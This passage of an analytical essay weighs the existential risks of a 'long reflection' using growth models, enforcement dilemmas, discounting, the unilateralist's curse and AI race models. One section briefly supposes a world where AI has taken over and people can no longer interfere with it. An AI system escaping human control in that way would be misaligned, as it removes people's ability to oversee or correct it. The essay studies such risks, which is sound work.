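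Suppose, for example, that existing technology creates a risk of 0.1% a year, and that new inventions add 0.4% a year at today's pace, rising with the square of the pace. A year of progress at today's pace then carries a total risk of 0.5%. At half the pace, the same progress takes two years and carries a risk of 0.2% from existing technology and 0.2% from new inventions, or 0.4% in total, which is the lowest possible. At a tenth of the pace, it takes ten years and the risk is 1.04%. If existing technology were ten times safer, the safest pace would drop to about a sixth of today's, and it would reach zero only if existing technology carried no risk at all.

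The economics doesn't support 2PM's general rule that governments and companies should respond to danger by speeding up. In the example, a society at today's pace should slow down by half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology, because much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from bringing strict regulation sooner.

### Reflecting with frozen technology

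The growth model gives a reason not to freeze technology at a dangerous level during the reflection. This objection applies most strongly to Dai's version, in which everyone halts technological progress. It applies less to MacAskill's, which would postpone space settlement and other permanent choices but let people keep inventing.

However, "inevitable" refers to unlimited time, and a reflection is meant to end. In the 2024 example, a society that froze technology today would keep its 0.1% yearly risk and avoid the coming peak in risk. It would be safer than a growing society for about 250 to 300 years, by a rough calculation from the model's equations. After about 430 years, it would have run more risk than the growing society would face in its entire future.

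Even after a temporary freeze, society would still face the peak in risk. If people in the example reflected for 250 years and then resumed growth, they would have a 78% chance of surviving the freeze and a 65% chance of surviving the growth that followed, or about 51% overall, compared with 65% for a society that never stopped. A freeze of *T* years at a yearly hazard *h* reduces overall risk only if it lowers the total hazard of the later period of growth by more than *hT*. In the example, that period has a total hazard of about 0.43, so a freeze longer than 430 years could not reduce overall risk even if it made the later growth perfectly safe.

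These limits depend on the 0.1% figure. At McAleese's figure for state risks, about 0.003% a year, a 10,000-year freeze would carry a total risk of 26%. Much of the disagreement about freezing technology is therefore about how dangerous today's technology would be if it advanced no further.

People could also freeze some technologies and not others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that helps people engineer pathogens may well reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research. They give an example in which safety measures improve on a schedule that doesn't depend on other technology. Speeding up everything else can then turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. The same example supports a selective freeze. If a reflecting society froze dangerous technologies when the hazard was 0.1% a year, and its defences then halved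 that hazard every century, its chance of surviving indefinitely would be 87%.

A selective freeze requires people to tell dangerous research from protective research in advance, but the two overlap. For instance, scientists who study how viruses spread between mammals may learn how to both stop and start a pandemic.

A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the present risk may be low and the future peak, perhaps from AI, extremely high. Faster progress would then bring the danger sooner. If going through the peak carried a 50% chance of catastrophe and the present risk were 0.01% a year, the total risk from waiting would take about 6,900 years to reach 50%. Delay makes sense if people can use the time to lower the peak, or if they might decide never to go through it. If they are certain to go through it eventually and learn nothing in the meantime,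 waiting only adds to their risk.

Competition could also undermine the growth model, which assumes a planner who takes only risks worth taking. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. If AI development works like this, a richer society may face more danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and they call for more research on how regulation of risky technology fails.

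*Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that it is a mistake to treat a technological standstill as the safe option, since both standing still and advancing carry risks. People who agree that a standstill is dangerous can still disagree about whether to speed up, develop technologies selectively or stop.

### If growth keeps raising the risk

Risk does not peak in every growth model. In the version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* that ties the extinction rate to the logarithm of consumption, the yearly risk keeps rising for as long as the economy grows. The paper considers a world in which AI has taken over and people can no longer interfere with what it does, so their wealth doesn't buy them safety as it does in the growth model where risk eventually falls.

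*The Economics of p(doom)* suggests that after such a takeover, output might eventually grow as quickly as computing hardware has, by 20% to 30% a year. If, to use an invented figure, each tenfold increase in consumption added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk, the added risk over a century would total about 4% at 2% growth and about 38% at 25% growth. Under this rule, people trying to survive a reflection of any given length would want as little growth as possible.

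In the same paper, a benevolent planner who cannot reduce the extinction risk to zero may prefer not to build AI of this kind at all. That result reverses only if extra consumption can keep improving people's lives without limit, because the gains from rapid growth can then outweigh the risk of losing everything. The growth model also depends on whether well-being has a ceiling. If it does, rich people gain little from more growth and a great deal from staying alive, so they spend on safety when that is possible and otherwise refuse to take the risk. The two papers therefore differ less on what people want than on whether anyone will still be able to act on it.

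Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) asks, as a question of science policy, what pausing science would do if discoveries might bring on a time of perils. According to Clancy, standard economic models predict that societies will put safety ahead of growth as they get richer, and he finds this consistent with the data. He sees the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous, but people who become rich sooner also turn to safety sooner, so they may live through fewer dangerous years.

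The effect of a pause depends on when it happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that science will produce dangerous technology in 20 years and reliable protection a century after that, and that each year in between carries a 0.1% risk. If everyone stopped doing science for ten years now, both would arrive ten years later, and the dangerous period would still last a century. If everyone stopped for ten years halfway through that period, it would last 110 years, and the total risk would rise by about one percentage point. An early pause would shorten the dangerous period only if protection came from something the pause didn't delay, such as a treaty that governments would sign by a certain date anyway.

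A reflection that halts science altogether would therefore be safest if it began before dangerous technologies were developed. It has been too late to do this for nuclear weapons since the 1940s, but it may still be possible for pathogens and AI systems far more dangerous than today's.

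## How reflection itself raises or lowers the risk

A society that bans dangerous technologies or space settlement needs someone to enforce the ban. Enforcement can create new dangers and remove some existing ones, so the yearly risk during a reflection depends partly on how people organise it.

### A worldwide enforcer

The economist Robin Hanson (2021) argues in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* that people's small choices tend to shift in the same direction, and within a few decades add up to social changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent such changes for centuries, a global authority would have to interfere in daily life far more than one that only prevented nuclear war and pandemics. Hanson thinks it would deserve to be called a world government.

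People who grew up in a static world of debate would come to see it as normal, and perhaps as ideal. If ending the ban required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal. The regime might then last forever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

A good rule for ending a reflection is hard to write. Suppose that ten blocs govern the world and that, once the work is done, each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to stop. If all ten must agree, the reflection has only an 11% chance of ending. If any bloc can end the ban alone, and each has a 2% chance per decade of doing so, the ban has only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Majority rule avoids both extremes, but the minority has to accept a permanent decision it opposes.

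Ord, commenting on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), says Hanson is attacking a straw man. Ord and MacAskill would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, and only until people found a way to make the risk of each one low. This answers the claim that all of society would have to stand still. But the narrower ban would still need inspectors with access to every large data centre and launch site worldwide for as long as it lasted.

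The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), explains why power on that scale might become permanent. A totalitarian regime lasts if it can keep producing loyal successors. While freer countries exist, it must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their faith in the system, or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so Caplan considers movement towards one the great political danger.

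Hanson doubts that today's forms of government could run the world for long. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries more about futarchy, his own proposal that people vote on goals and let betting markets choose the policies. If a world futarchy aimed to preserve itself and keep its residents content, it might block every rival while the culture drifted towards extinction. A government enforcing a long reflection would probably collapse before the reflection ended if it were weak, but might stay in power long afterwards if it were strong.

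The same institutions could also make the world safer. Inspectors who can find a hidden data centre can probably also find a weapons laboratory, and Hanson accepts that global governance can suppress wars between states. Ord's estimates for nuclear war and pandemics come to about 0.035% a year, or 3.4% per century. An enforcer that eliminated both risks would still raise the total risk if it had a greater chance than that of becoming a permanent tyranny. If it also eliminated the risk from unaligned AI, the threshold would rise to about 13% per century. The case for a powerful enforcer therefore depends mainly on how dangerous AI is.

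### Keeping a ban for centuries

Institutions also decay. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* compares global governance with systems that get worse as they age. As programmers add to software, its parts come to depend on one another so heavily that every change is difficult, and eventually they replace it. Legal codes become similarly tangled unless someone simplifies them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Industries with many competing firms keep improving, but a world government would have no competitors. Hanson offers this as a question to investigate.

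*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used the statistics of human survival to study how long premodern states lasted. It covered 324 states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and some states lasted for millennia. If a world authority aged the same way, it would become more fragile just as people were forgetting the dangers that led them to create it. But the comparison is loose, because neighbours often conquered premodern states, and a world government would have none.

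When an institution falls, its successor may adopt the same rules. Suppose that the bodies guarding a reflection fail at a rate of 0.3% a year and that nine out of ten successors keep the ban. The ban then has a 74% chance of lasting a thousand years. If only half of the successors keep it, the chance drops to 22%. Flexibility may matter as much as strength. The University of Exeter, in its account of the study, reports that some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". An authority that exists to keep one rule unchanged may find it difficult to reinvent itself.

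In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that people would remain willing to wait. A 10,000-year reflection would require some 500 generations to make sacrifices for people further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are from us. How much they sacrifice depends on what is banned. Hardly anyone would live to benefit from the settlement of the galaxy, so most people would lose little if it were banned, but a ban on superintelligence might deprive them of cures and wealth that they would have lived to enjoy.

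Stocker suggests that people might wait more willingly if they lived long enough to see the reflection end, but he notes that life extension is among the things a reflection is supposed to consider before anyone adopts them. Longer lives would also help rulers stay in power. Caplan thinks the great technological danger is anything that helps a totalitarian regime solve its succession problem.

Fear of cheating could end the reflection early even if most people supported it. Stocker argues that the first group to explore the galaxy might gain enough to make breaking a ban on exploration worthwhile. If everyone knew this, they would expect the reflection to fail, which would make breaking the ban even more attractive. The chance of completing the reflection would then fall to zero.

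This conclusion is too strong, because it leaves out inspection. Let *W* be the value to a group of a completed reflection, and *G* what it would gain by successfully breaking the ban first. Let *q* be the chance that everyone else keeps the ban, and *d* the chance that inspectors stop an attempt to break it. If the group gets nothing when it is stopped or when somebody else breaks the ban first, it does better to keep the ban as long as

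*qW* > (1 − *d*)*G*.

If *G* is 60% of *W* and there are no inspectors, a group keeps the ban only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that everyone else will. If inspectors stop half of all attempts, a 30% chance is enough. A starship would be hard to build in secret, so inspectors might stop nearly every attempt to build one, but a secret AI project would probably be harder to find.

The inequality also shows which groups are most likely to break the ban. A religious movement that expects the final decision to condemn its central teaching has a low *W*, and so has good reason to act before the decision. This danger could grow as people begin to see how the debate will end. This reasoning assumes that the winners will impose their conclusion on everyone else. Guaranteeing that every group keeps some resources, as in MacAskill's division of the universe into ten billion shares, would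 reduce the danger.

A reliable ban also removes a strong reason to race to build superintelligence. Stocker observes that the Allies may have been rational to develop nuclear weapons, despite the risk to humanity, so that the Axis powers would not be the only ones to have them. A government that can verify that its rivals are not building superintelligence no longer has that reason, although it may still want superintelligence for its own ends.

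### Keeping everyone on one planet

Postponing space settlement leaves all of humanity exposed to the same disasters. The added risk depends on what share of the total comes from disasters that distant settlements would survive. Suppose the total risk is 0.1% a year. If half of it came from such disasters, and settlements removed that half, the chance of surviving a thousand years would rise from 37% to 61%. If only a tenth of the risk came from such disasters, removing it would raise the chance to 41%.

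The smaller gain is more realistic because, as Thorstad points out, settlements offer little protection against AI or engineered pathogens. Settlements also can't protect humanity until they can survive without supplies from Earth, which might take longer than a reflection of a few centuries.

Kao suggests in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the settlers could do the reflecting during their journeys, which might last thousands of years or more. If they concluded that settlement was wrong, they could turn back, but nobody on Earth could force them to. Travellers whose ancestors had spent centuries heading for a new planet would also find it hard to judge the question impartially.

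### Thinking in a static society

Some critics argue that a long pause would make people worse at thinking. Acting on false beliefs often leads to failure. Armies with poor intelligence lose battles, and firms that misjudge their customers go bankrupt. If a reflecting society gave up growth and expansion as well as war, it would lose many of these checks on its beliefs. Ideas would then spread more for other reasons, such as being fun to believe or helping people shame their opponents. Without growth, people could get richer only at one another's expense, so they would start from the conclusion that they deserve a larger share and use moral arguments to claim it. Such a society might settle on poor values or fail to recognise a new danger.

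The criticism is strongest against a reflection that halts economic growth, which MacAskill does not ask for. He wants societies to try different ways of living and people to move fairly freely between them, because migration gives some evidence about which societies are better. The critics reply that this evidence can mislead, since a country may be pleasant to live in because it extorts resources from its neighbours. MacAskill also suggests that there might be limits on the size of a country's population, so that no country could conquer the rest. Such limits could keep people out of the countries they most want to enter.

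Japan largely isolated itself from the 1630s to the 1850s, and the critics note that this produced no great intellectual advance. However, Japan was also mostly at peace during that time. Economic and military competition is also a poor test of moral ideas, since Rome succeeded for centuries with an economy that relied on slaves. The critics are more convincing when they say that practical work trains people to follow an argument wherever it leads, and that people can then use this habit in ethics. But the critics offer little evidence that the habit carries over.

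Hanson applies a similar argument to whole cultures in *Dangers of Competent Governance*. He thinks weak governance may be a big reason past societies competed so much, and that this competition drove cultural evolution. With stronger governance, societies could function with less competition, so their cultures could drift further into dysfunction.

Stocker doubts that philosophers do better work when they are cut off from ordinary pressures. Thucydides wanted to write a history that would last forever, but he could write it only because he lived in a particular place at a particular time. Philosophers in a long reflection would also be subject to the biases of their own society, as Aristotle was when he defended slavery in a society that depended on it. If people had created and destroyed trillions of conscious AI systems to make the reflection possible, later philosophers might be reluctant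 to conclude that those systems had mattered morally.

Ord credits the moral progress of the past three thousand years to a messy process that included philosophy, politics, civil society and religion, and he wants that process to continue during the reflection. He is wary of giving it a formal structure, which might make it more likely to get stuck. People would still work, campaign and argue with their neighbours. But if humanity had already solved its most urgent problems, they might never form the strong moral commitments that people often develop when they see suffering.

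A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that moral progress comes largely from people with different blind spots pointing out one another's errors. People who are unsure of their values therefore have a reason to protect groups they disagree with, because destroying a group also ends its criticism. Only people who accept that they might be wrong will find this persuasive, and Dai thinks people badly overestimate their competence in philosophy. The commenter also warns that if society hands much of its thinking to AI, a few prolific systems with little variety in their output could dominate the debate.

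Stocker also questions whether there is a single answer. The classical and Christian ideals have influenced each other for two thousand years, yet he thinks they remain irreconcilable. If good values can be incompatible, the debate may have no natural end. People might also come to value the reflection for its own sake, and the risk would keep accumulating.

### Finding dangers and remedies

Deliberation can lower the risk by giving people time to study a technology before they use it. Ord says he always pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, partly because people don't have to take the risk of building it. They could develop narrower and safer tools instead, as they have with Wikipedia and theorem provers. Scientists would also learn what is physically achievable and which paths involve irreversible steps.

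Ord and Dai disagree about whether humanity can make the world safe before it reflects on its values. Dai argues that humanity's flaws could lead the deliberation permanently astray, or that people could end it early out of collective overconfidence. He therefore thinks humanity can reach existential security only after largely correcting those flaws. Ord would still deal with the immediate dangers first, and he expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That was often true in the past, when even the worst rulers died and their empires eventually fell, but it is less likely to be true of a government that uses AI to enforce its laws.

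Restraint may also prevent collapse directly. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) cites Wong and Bartlett's hypothesis that civilisations either burn out through ever-faster growth or deliberately curb their expansion and reach a long-term equilibrium. No known civilisation has curbed its expansion this way on a planetary scale, so the hypothesis remains untested.

Stocker's best reply to his own objections is that the reflection might be very short. By one estimate, all the humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental computations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² per second. If moral inquiry is mostly computation, such a machine might finish it within days, leaving almost no time for institutions to decay. Stocker doubts that philosophy works like this. He also points out that people would first have to build the computer and could make irreversible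 mistakes in the meantime.

### Why fear of extinction can make people less patient

In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that learning about a danger may make people less willing to pay to prevent it. They examine how the risk of extinction changes the weight that people give to the future.

Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying and *M* the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person who has no other reason to discount the future gives a benefit *t* years away the weight

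[(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)]ᵗ.

The risks of individual death and extinction both make that person impatient. If births balance deaths, someone who cares equally about every present and future member of their family line gives a benefit *t* periods away the weight (1 − *M*)ᵗ, where *M* is the risk of extinction in each period. Individual deaths don't affect this weight because descendants will enjoy whatever the dead would have enjoyed. Extinction risk still lowers it because extinction ends every family at once.

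Alarming news therefore raises the discount rate proportionally more for altruists, whose patience a reflection needs most. If *m* is 1.25% and people raise their estimate of *M* from 0.1% to 0.5%, the selfish person's discount rate rises by about 30%, from 1.35% to 1.75%. The altruist's rate rises fivefold, and the weight they give to a benefit a century away falls from 90% to 61%.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the risk of extinction could reinforce itself. As people come to see extinction as more likely, they care less about the future and invest less in preventing extinction, which makes it more likely still. In the model, people respond to the risk they believe they face, so a false alarm could also start the cycle. The one exception is that people who are convinced a measure will work can support it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. Growiec and Prettner recommend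 binding international agreements on issues such as AI safety and biological weapons, because these make collective decisions more farsighted.

The conclusion about prevention goes further than the model, which derives discount rates but doesn't include a choice about how much to spend on safety. In Thorstad's simplest model, halving the current risk is worth the same whether that risk is high or low, so a higher risk does not always weaken the case for prevention. The paradox applies more clearly to slow projects. A defence that takes 50 years to build has a 95% chance of being finished before humanity goes extinct if the yearly risk is 0.1%, but only a 78% chance if it is 0.5%.

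Ordinary impatience is also a much larger obstacle than the fear of extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which people discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while models of whole economies typically use about 5%. Even at 5%, a benefit a century away counts for less than 1% of what it would count for today.

A long reflection is a slow project. For the altruist in the model, the results of a 500-year reflection have 61% of their full weight if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 22% if it is 0.3%. People who learn that they will probably not finish can reasonably become less willing to wait. But if they also cut spending on safety because the future looks short, they add to the danger. People in a reflection should therefore publish remedies along with their warnings where they can. A long period of safety makes people more patient, but they may also stop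 taking precautions.

### When reflection makes the world safer

The table compares two bans, using Ord's average yearly risk and invented figures for everything else. The narrow ban covers superintelligence and a few other radical technologies. The broad ban is meant to prevent every change that would be hard to reverse.

| | No reflection | Narrow ban | Broad ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk at the start | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
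| Risk that the ban prevents | 0 | −0.10% | −0.12% |
| Risk of permanent tyranny | 0 | +0.01% | +0.10% |
| Risk that the ban fails and people race | 0 | +0.02% | +0.03% |
| Risk from weaker science and defences | 0 | 0 | +0.02% |
| Total yearly risk | 0.18% | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| Chance of surviving 500 years | 41% | 58% | 35% |

The broad ban prevents more of the original danger but still leaves the world less safe. A reflection is most likely to reduce risk if it forbids only a few acts that inspectors can detect, allows growth and disagreement to continue, and gives the enforcer powers that expire unless people renew them. If existing weapons cause most of the risk, a ban on new technology does little to reduce it, and the reflection helps only if its institutions also control those weapons.

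Little of this rests on evidence. Historical data show that premodern states became more vulnerable during their first two centuries, and experiments show that people discount the future heavily. Argument alone supports the claims that enforcement would lead to permanent tyranny, that static societies reason worse about ethics, that fear of extinction reduces spending on prevention, that a ban would calm a race, and that people would notice traps in time. The comparison in the table is therefore fragile. If the broad ban's risk of permanent tyranny were 0.05% a year instead of 0.10%, that ban would also make the world safer than no reflection.

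## Whether many powerful actors make the wait more dangerous

A ban on superintelligence or space settlement has to restrain everyone who could break it. As more states, companies or individuals become able to do so, the chance grows that one of them will cause a catastrophe by accident, by misjudgement or on purpose. This danger is separate from whether people have settled their values. Ten states could permanently settle their aims and still have weapons to use against each other, while a single world authority could deliberate for centuries without armed rivals.

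| | Values unsettled | Values settled |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant actor | Few independent triggers and little war, but the actor's errors and abuses reach everyone | Low yearly risk, and a future as good or as bad as the actor's aims |
| Many powerful actors | Many triggers, and nobody knows what rivals will want later (roughly the world today) | Many triggers, but rivals know whether their aims are compatible |

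A world with many powerful actors can be very dangerous without giving anyone a strong reason to stop reflecting. Much of the danger would continue after values were settled, so it would not count towards the excess hazard.

### How risk grows with the number of actors

If *n* actors each have an independent yearly chance *p* of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

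1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If ten actors each have a 1% chance per year of causing an existential catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6% a year. Humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving a century with one such actor, but about one chance in 23,000 with ten. Each of the ten would have to keep its risk near 0.001% a year for humanity to have a 90% chance of completing a thousand-year reflection.

Real actors are rarely independent, because they buy the same software and copy one another's designs. If half of each actor's 1% risk came from a flaw that would strike all ten at once, the total risk would be 5.4%, and if all of it did, the total would be only 1%. Polborn (2025) models the second case in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, a technology becomes catastrophic above some unknown level of power that is the same for everyone, so the most reckless developer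 alone determines the risk. His example is the fear in the Manhattan Project that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that had been possible, the first test would have ended the world, no matter how many other countries were planning tests.

Having more actors also adds to the danger because any two of them can go to war. Two actors form only one pair, while ten form 45. If each pair carried the same risk of war, the total risk would grow roughly with the square of the number of actors.

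Deterrence can lower the risk of war between each pair of powerful actors. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom reports a common view among nuclear strategists that the Cold War became more stable by the mid-1960s, when each superpower could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Missile submarines helped because no attacker could expect to find them all. If there had been an easy way to track them, whichever side struck first might have survived almost unharmed, and each side's fear of being struck first could have started a war. Deterrence therefore depends on technology that may change during a long reflection. It also does little to prevent accidents.

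### When technology multiplies the actors

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

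His vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
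- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from mass destruction by threats of punishment. In a population of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people. If each had an independent chance of one in 10,000 a year of releasing something that nobody could contain, the chance of at least one release would be about 55% a year.

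He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines "devastation" as at least the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting more than a decade. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if the world never suffers an existential catastrophe.

One of the four remedies Bostrom discusses is a complete halt to technological development, which he calls unrealistic and so harmful that it could itself be an existential catastrophe, though he supports slowing the most dangerous research. Another is changing people's motives, which would help only a little. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from them by 5% or 10%, because a single user of a new weapon might be enough to devastate the world.

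The remaining remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a device around the neck that records sound and video for AI systems to check. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. But policing at home does not stop a government from starting a war, and states with more control over their citizens may fight bloodier ones, so states would also need a shared authority able to enforce agreements. Both systems would take years to build, perhaps longer than the time between the discovery of a dangerous technology and its first use. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

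Bostrom offers no overall verdict on these remedies, which carry their own dangers. For a reflecting society, the hypothesis mainly concerns the level of risk, not the excess hazard. Even if humanity agreed on its ultimate aims, a few thousand people would still reject them, so a society that had settled its values would need nearly the same protection as one still reflecting.

### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

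Actors with good motives can still cause a catastrophe. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, lowering the temperature for everyone.

In their model, each actor wants only the common good, but estimates an initiative's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a single actor has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. The formula is the same as for independent triggers, except that *p* is now the chance that an actor misjudges one proposal.

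Unsettled values could make this worse, because people who disagree about what is good as well as about the facts will probably differ more in their estimates. If the standard deviation of those estimates doubles to 2, the chance that at least one of four actors goes ahead rises from 50% to 77%. The curse also affects decisions that any one party can block, such as a treaty that every state must ratify.

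Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so. They can share their evidence, demand a higher estimated value before acting, or defer to a group decision even if they still disagree with it. In one version of the model, the best threshold for the estimated value is 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four, instead of zero. Letting the tallest person decide works nearly as well, because the decision no longer automatically goes to whoever has the most optimistic estimate.

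*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows how much the result depends on actors being naive. A rational actor reasons that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others' restraint is evidence against acting. In the post's example, there are 15 actors whose private impressions are right 75% of the time. In equilibrium, an actor with a favourable impression goes ahead only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, the chance that somebody carries out a harmful proposal is then about 43%, compared with 99% for naive actors. A majority vote would reduce the risk much further, approving the proposal less than 2% of the time.

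*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record does not support the principle, and notes that the principle's proponents concede this. A norm against all unilateral action would also silence some of the dissent that improves a reflection. A reflecting society could respond by applying the principle only to irreversible acts, such as launching self-replicating probes towards other stars. People could still publish unpopular moral arguments, which others would be free to reject.

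### Races between developers

Competition gives actors a reason to take risks that they recognise. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that differ in skill and can gain speed by giving up safety. The fastest team builds the first powerful AI, and its safety level determines the chance of disaster. Enmity measures how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival, from no worse than winning (0) to as bad as a disaster (1). If teams don't know anyone's skill, and skill matters about as much as risk-taking, full enmity produces a 50% chance of disaster with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these to zero and 60%. When two fully hostile teams learn each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams with similar skill see that they must give up safety to win.

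The newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues adds a limited budget that firms divide between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more dangerous. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size at which the firms themselves can expect to lose from AGI. According to UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms then have enough for both speed and caution.

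Above the critical size, firms still race because they would suffer as much from a rival's catastrophe as from their own. In an example with invented numbers, a catastrophe is worth −100 to a firm, its own safe victory 40, and a rival's safe victory 0, and AGI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe whoever builds it. Winning the race is then worth −2 on average, and losing it −30. The firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, an outcome worth 0, but if somebody will, it would rather win.

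Making the catastrophe worse does not change this preference. If the catastrophe were worth −1,000, winning and losing would both be worth 270 less, and the advantage of winning would still be 28. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result for the timing of deployment. The shared risk cancels out of each player's calculation, so the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone.

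The cancellation assumes that a rival will build AGI anyway and that the danger is the same whoever builds it. In the example, a firm with an even chance of winning should drop out if doing so gives more than about a 47% chance that nobody builds AGI. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, a 5% chance is enough. So severity matters again once one firm's restraint can influence the others. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

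The models differ on how the number of competitors affects the danger. In Polborn's earlier model, two rivals are usually the worst case, because with many competitors a small relaxation of safety seldom decides who wins. If the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, the temptation to relax safety is about 2.7 times as strong with two rivals as with ten. In the 2026 model, which Polborn co-wrote, more firms mean more danger. The results differ because firms in the later model must spend limited resources on safety, whereas restraint in the earlier one uses no resources directly. Reducing the number of competitors makes the later model safer if the industry's total resources stay the same, but in the earlier model it usually adds danger until only one developer is left.

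Races also make safety research less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that much of this research tries to identify when systems are becoming too capable to control. Such warnings are useful only if developers can stop when they receive them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research. If the race continued during a long reflection, the extra time would therefore provide less of the protection it is supposed to bring.

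### Rivals whose aims may change

The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states fight, since war destroys things they could have divided between them. Part of his answer is that states cannot always commit to keeping a bargain.

For example, an older power and its rival might dispute a territory. The older power would have a 60% chance of winning a war today, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the territory's value by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 50% of the territory to the older power and 30% to its rival, so both would do better with a 55–45 split. But if the rival is growing, the older power's chance of winning might fall to 30% in twenty years. Fighting would then be worth 20% of the territory to the older power, and the rival could demand the other 80%. The rival can promise today not to do so, but nobody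 could enforce the promise, so the older power may prefer to attack while it is still ahead.

Unsettled values make such promises weaker, because even sincere leaders of the rival may not know what their country will want after decades of moral debate. In the example, the older power should accept the 55–45 split only if it puts the chance of later exploitation below one in seven. If the rival had a 2% chance per decade of turning exploitative, the cumulative chance would pass one in seven after about 76 years, which is short compared with any proposed reflection.

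Uncertainty about a rival's aims becomes dangerous when power is also shifting rapidly. If the balance of power stayed the same, an older state could wait to see what its newer rival came to want and fight later on the same terms, so uncertainty alone would not justify an attack. AI could produce a rapid shift. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* argues that the first state with an AI able to dominate others militarily or economically would threaten all of them.

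Settling values doesn't always solve the problem either. A rival with fixed and hostile aims gives its neighbours more reason to attack than one that might still change its mind. A state could make its promises credible by irreversibly adopting aims compatible with its neighbours', but it would then have to stop reflecting. It would give up less by making binding commitments only about peace and borders and leaving its ultimate aims open.

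There is also a good argument that unsettled values make peace easier. People who doubt their own values have less to gain from imposing them and less to fear from a rival's success. Suppose the older power in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival's values are better, and values control of the territory accordingly. Victory is then worth 0.7 to it and defeat 0.3, instead of 1 and 0, while the loss from destruction is unchanged. Fighting is now worth 0.44 and the 55–45 split 0.52. The older power should accept the split unless the chance of later exploitation exceeds 57%, compared with 14% when it was certain of its own values. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, lower enmity likewise always reduces the risk.

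This argument requires leaders to doubt that their own values are better than their rivals'. A government may be unsure what is ultimately good but still be sure that its rival's values are worse, or it may care more about staying in power than about whose values are right. Rivals must also be able to tell that a government's doubts are real, and a state preparing for war has good reason to fake them. It is unknown how much moral uncertainty would calm real rivals.

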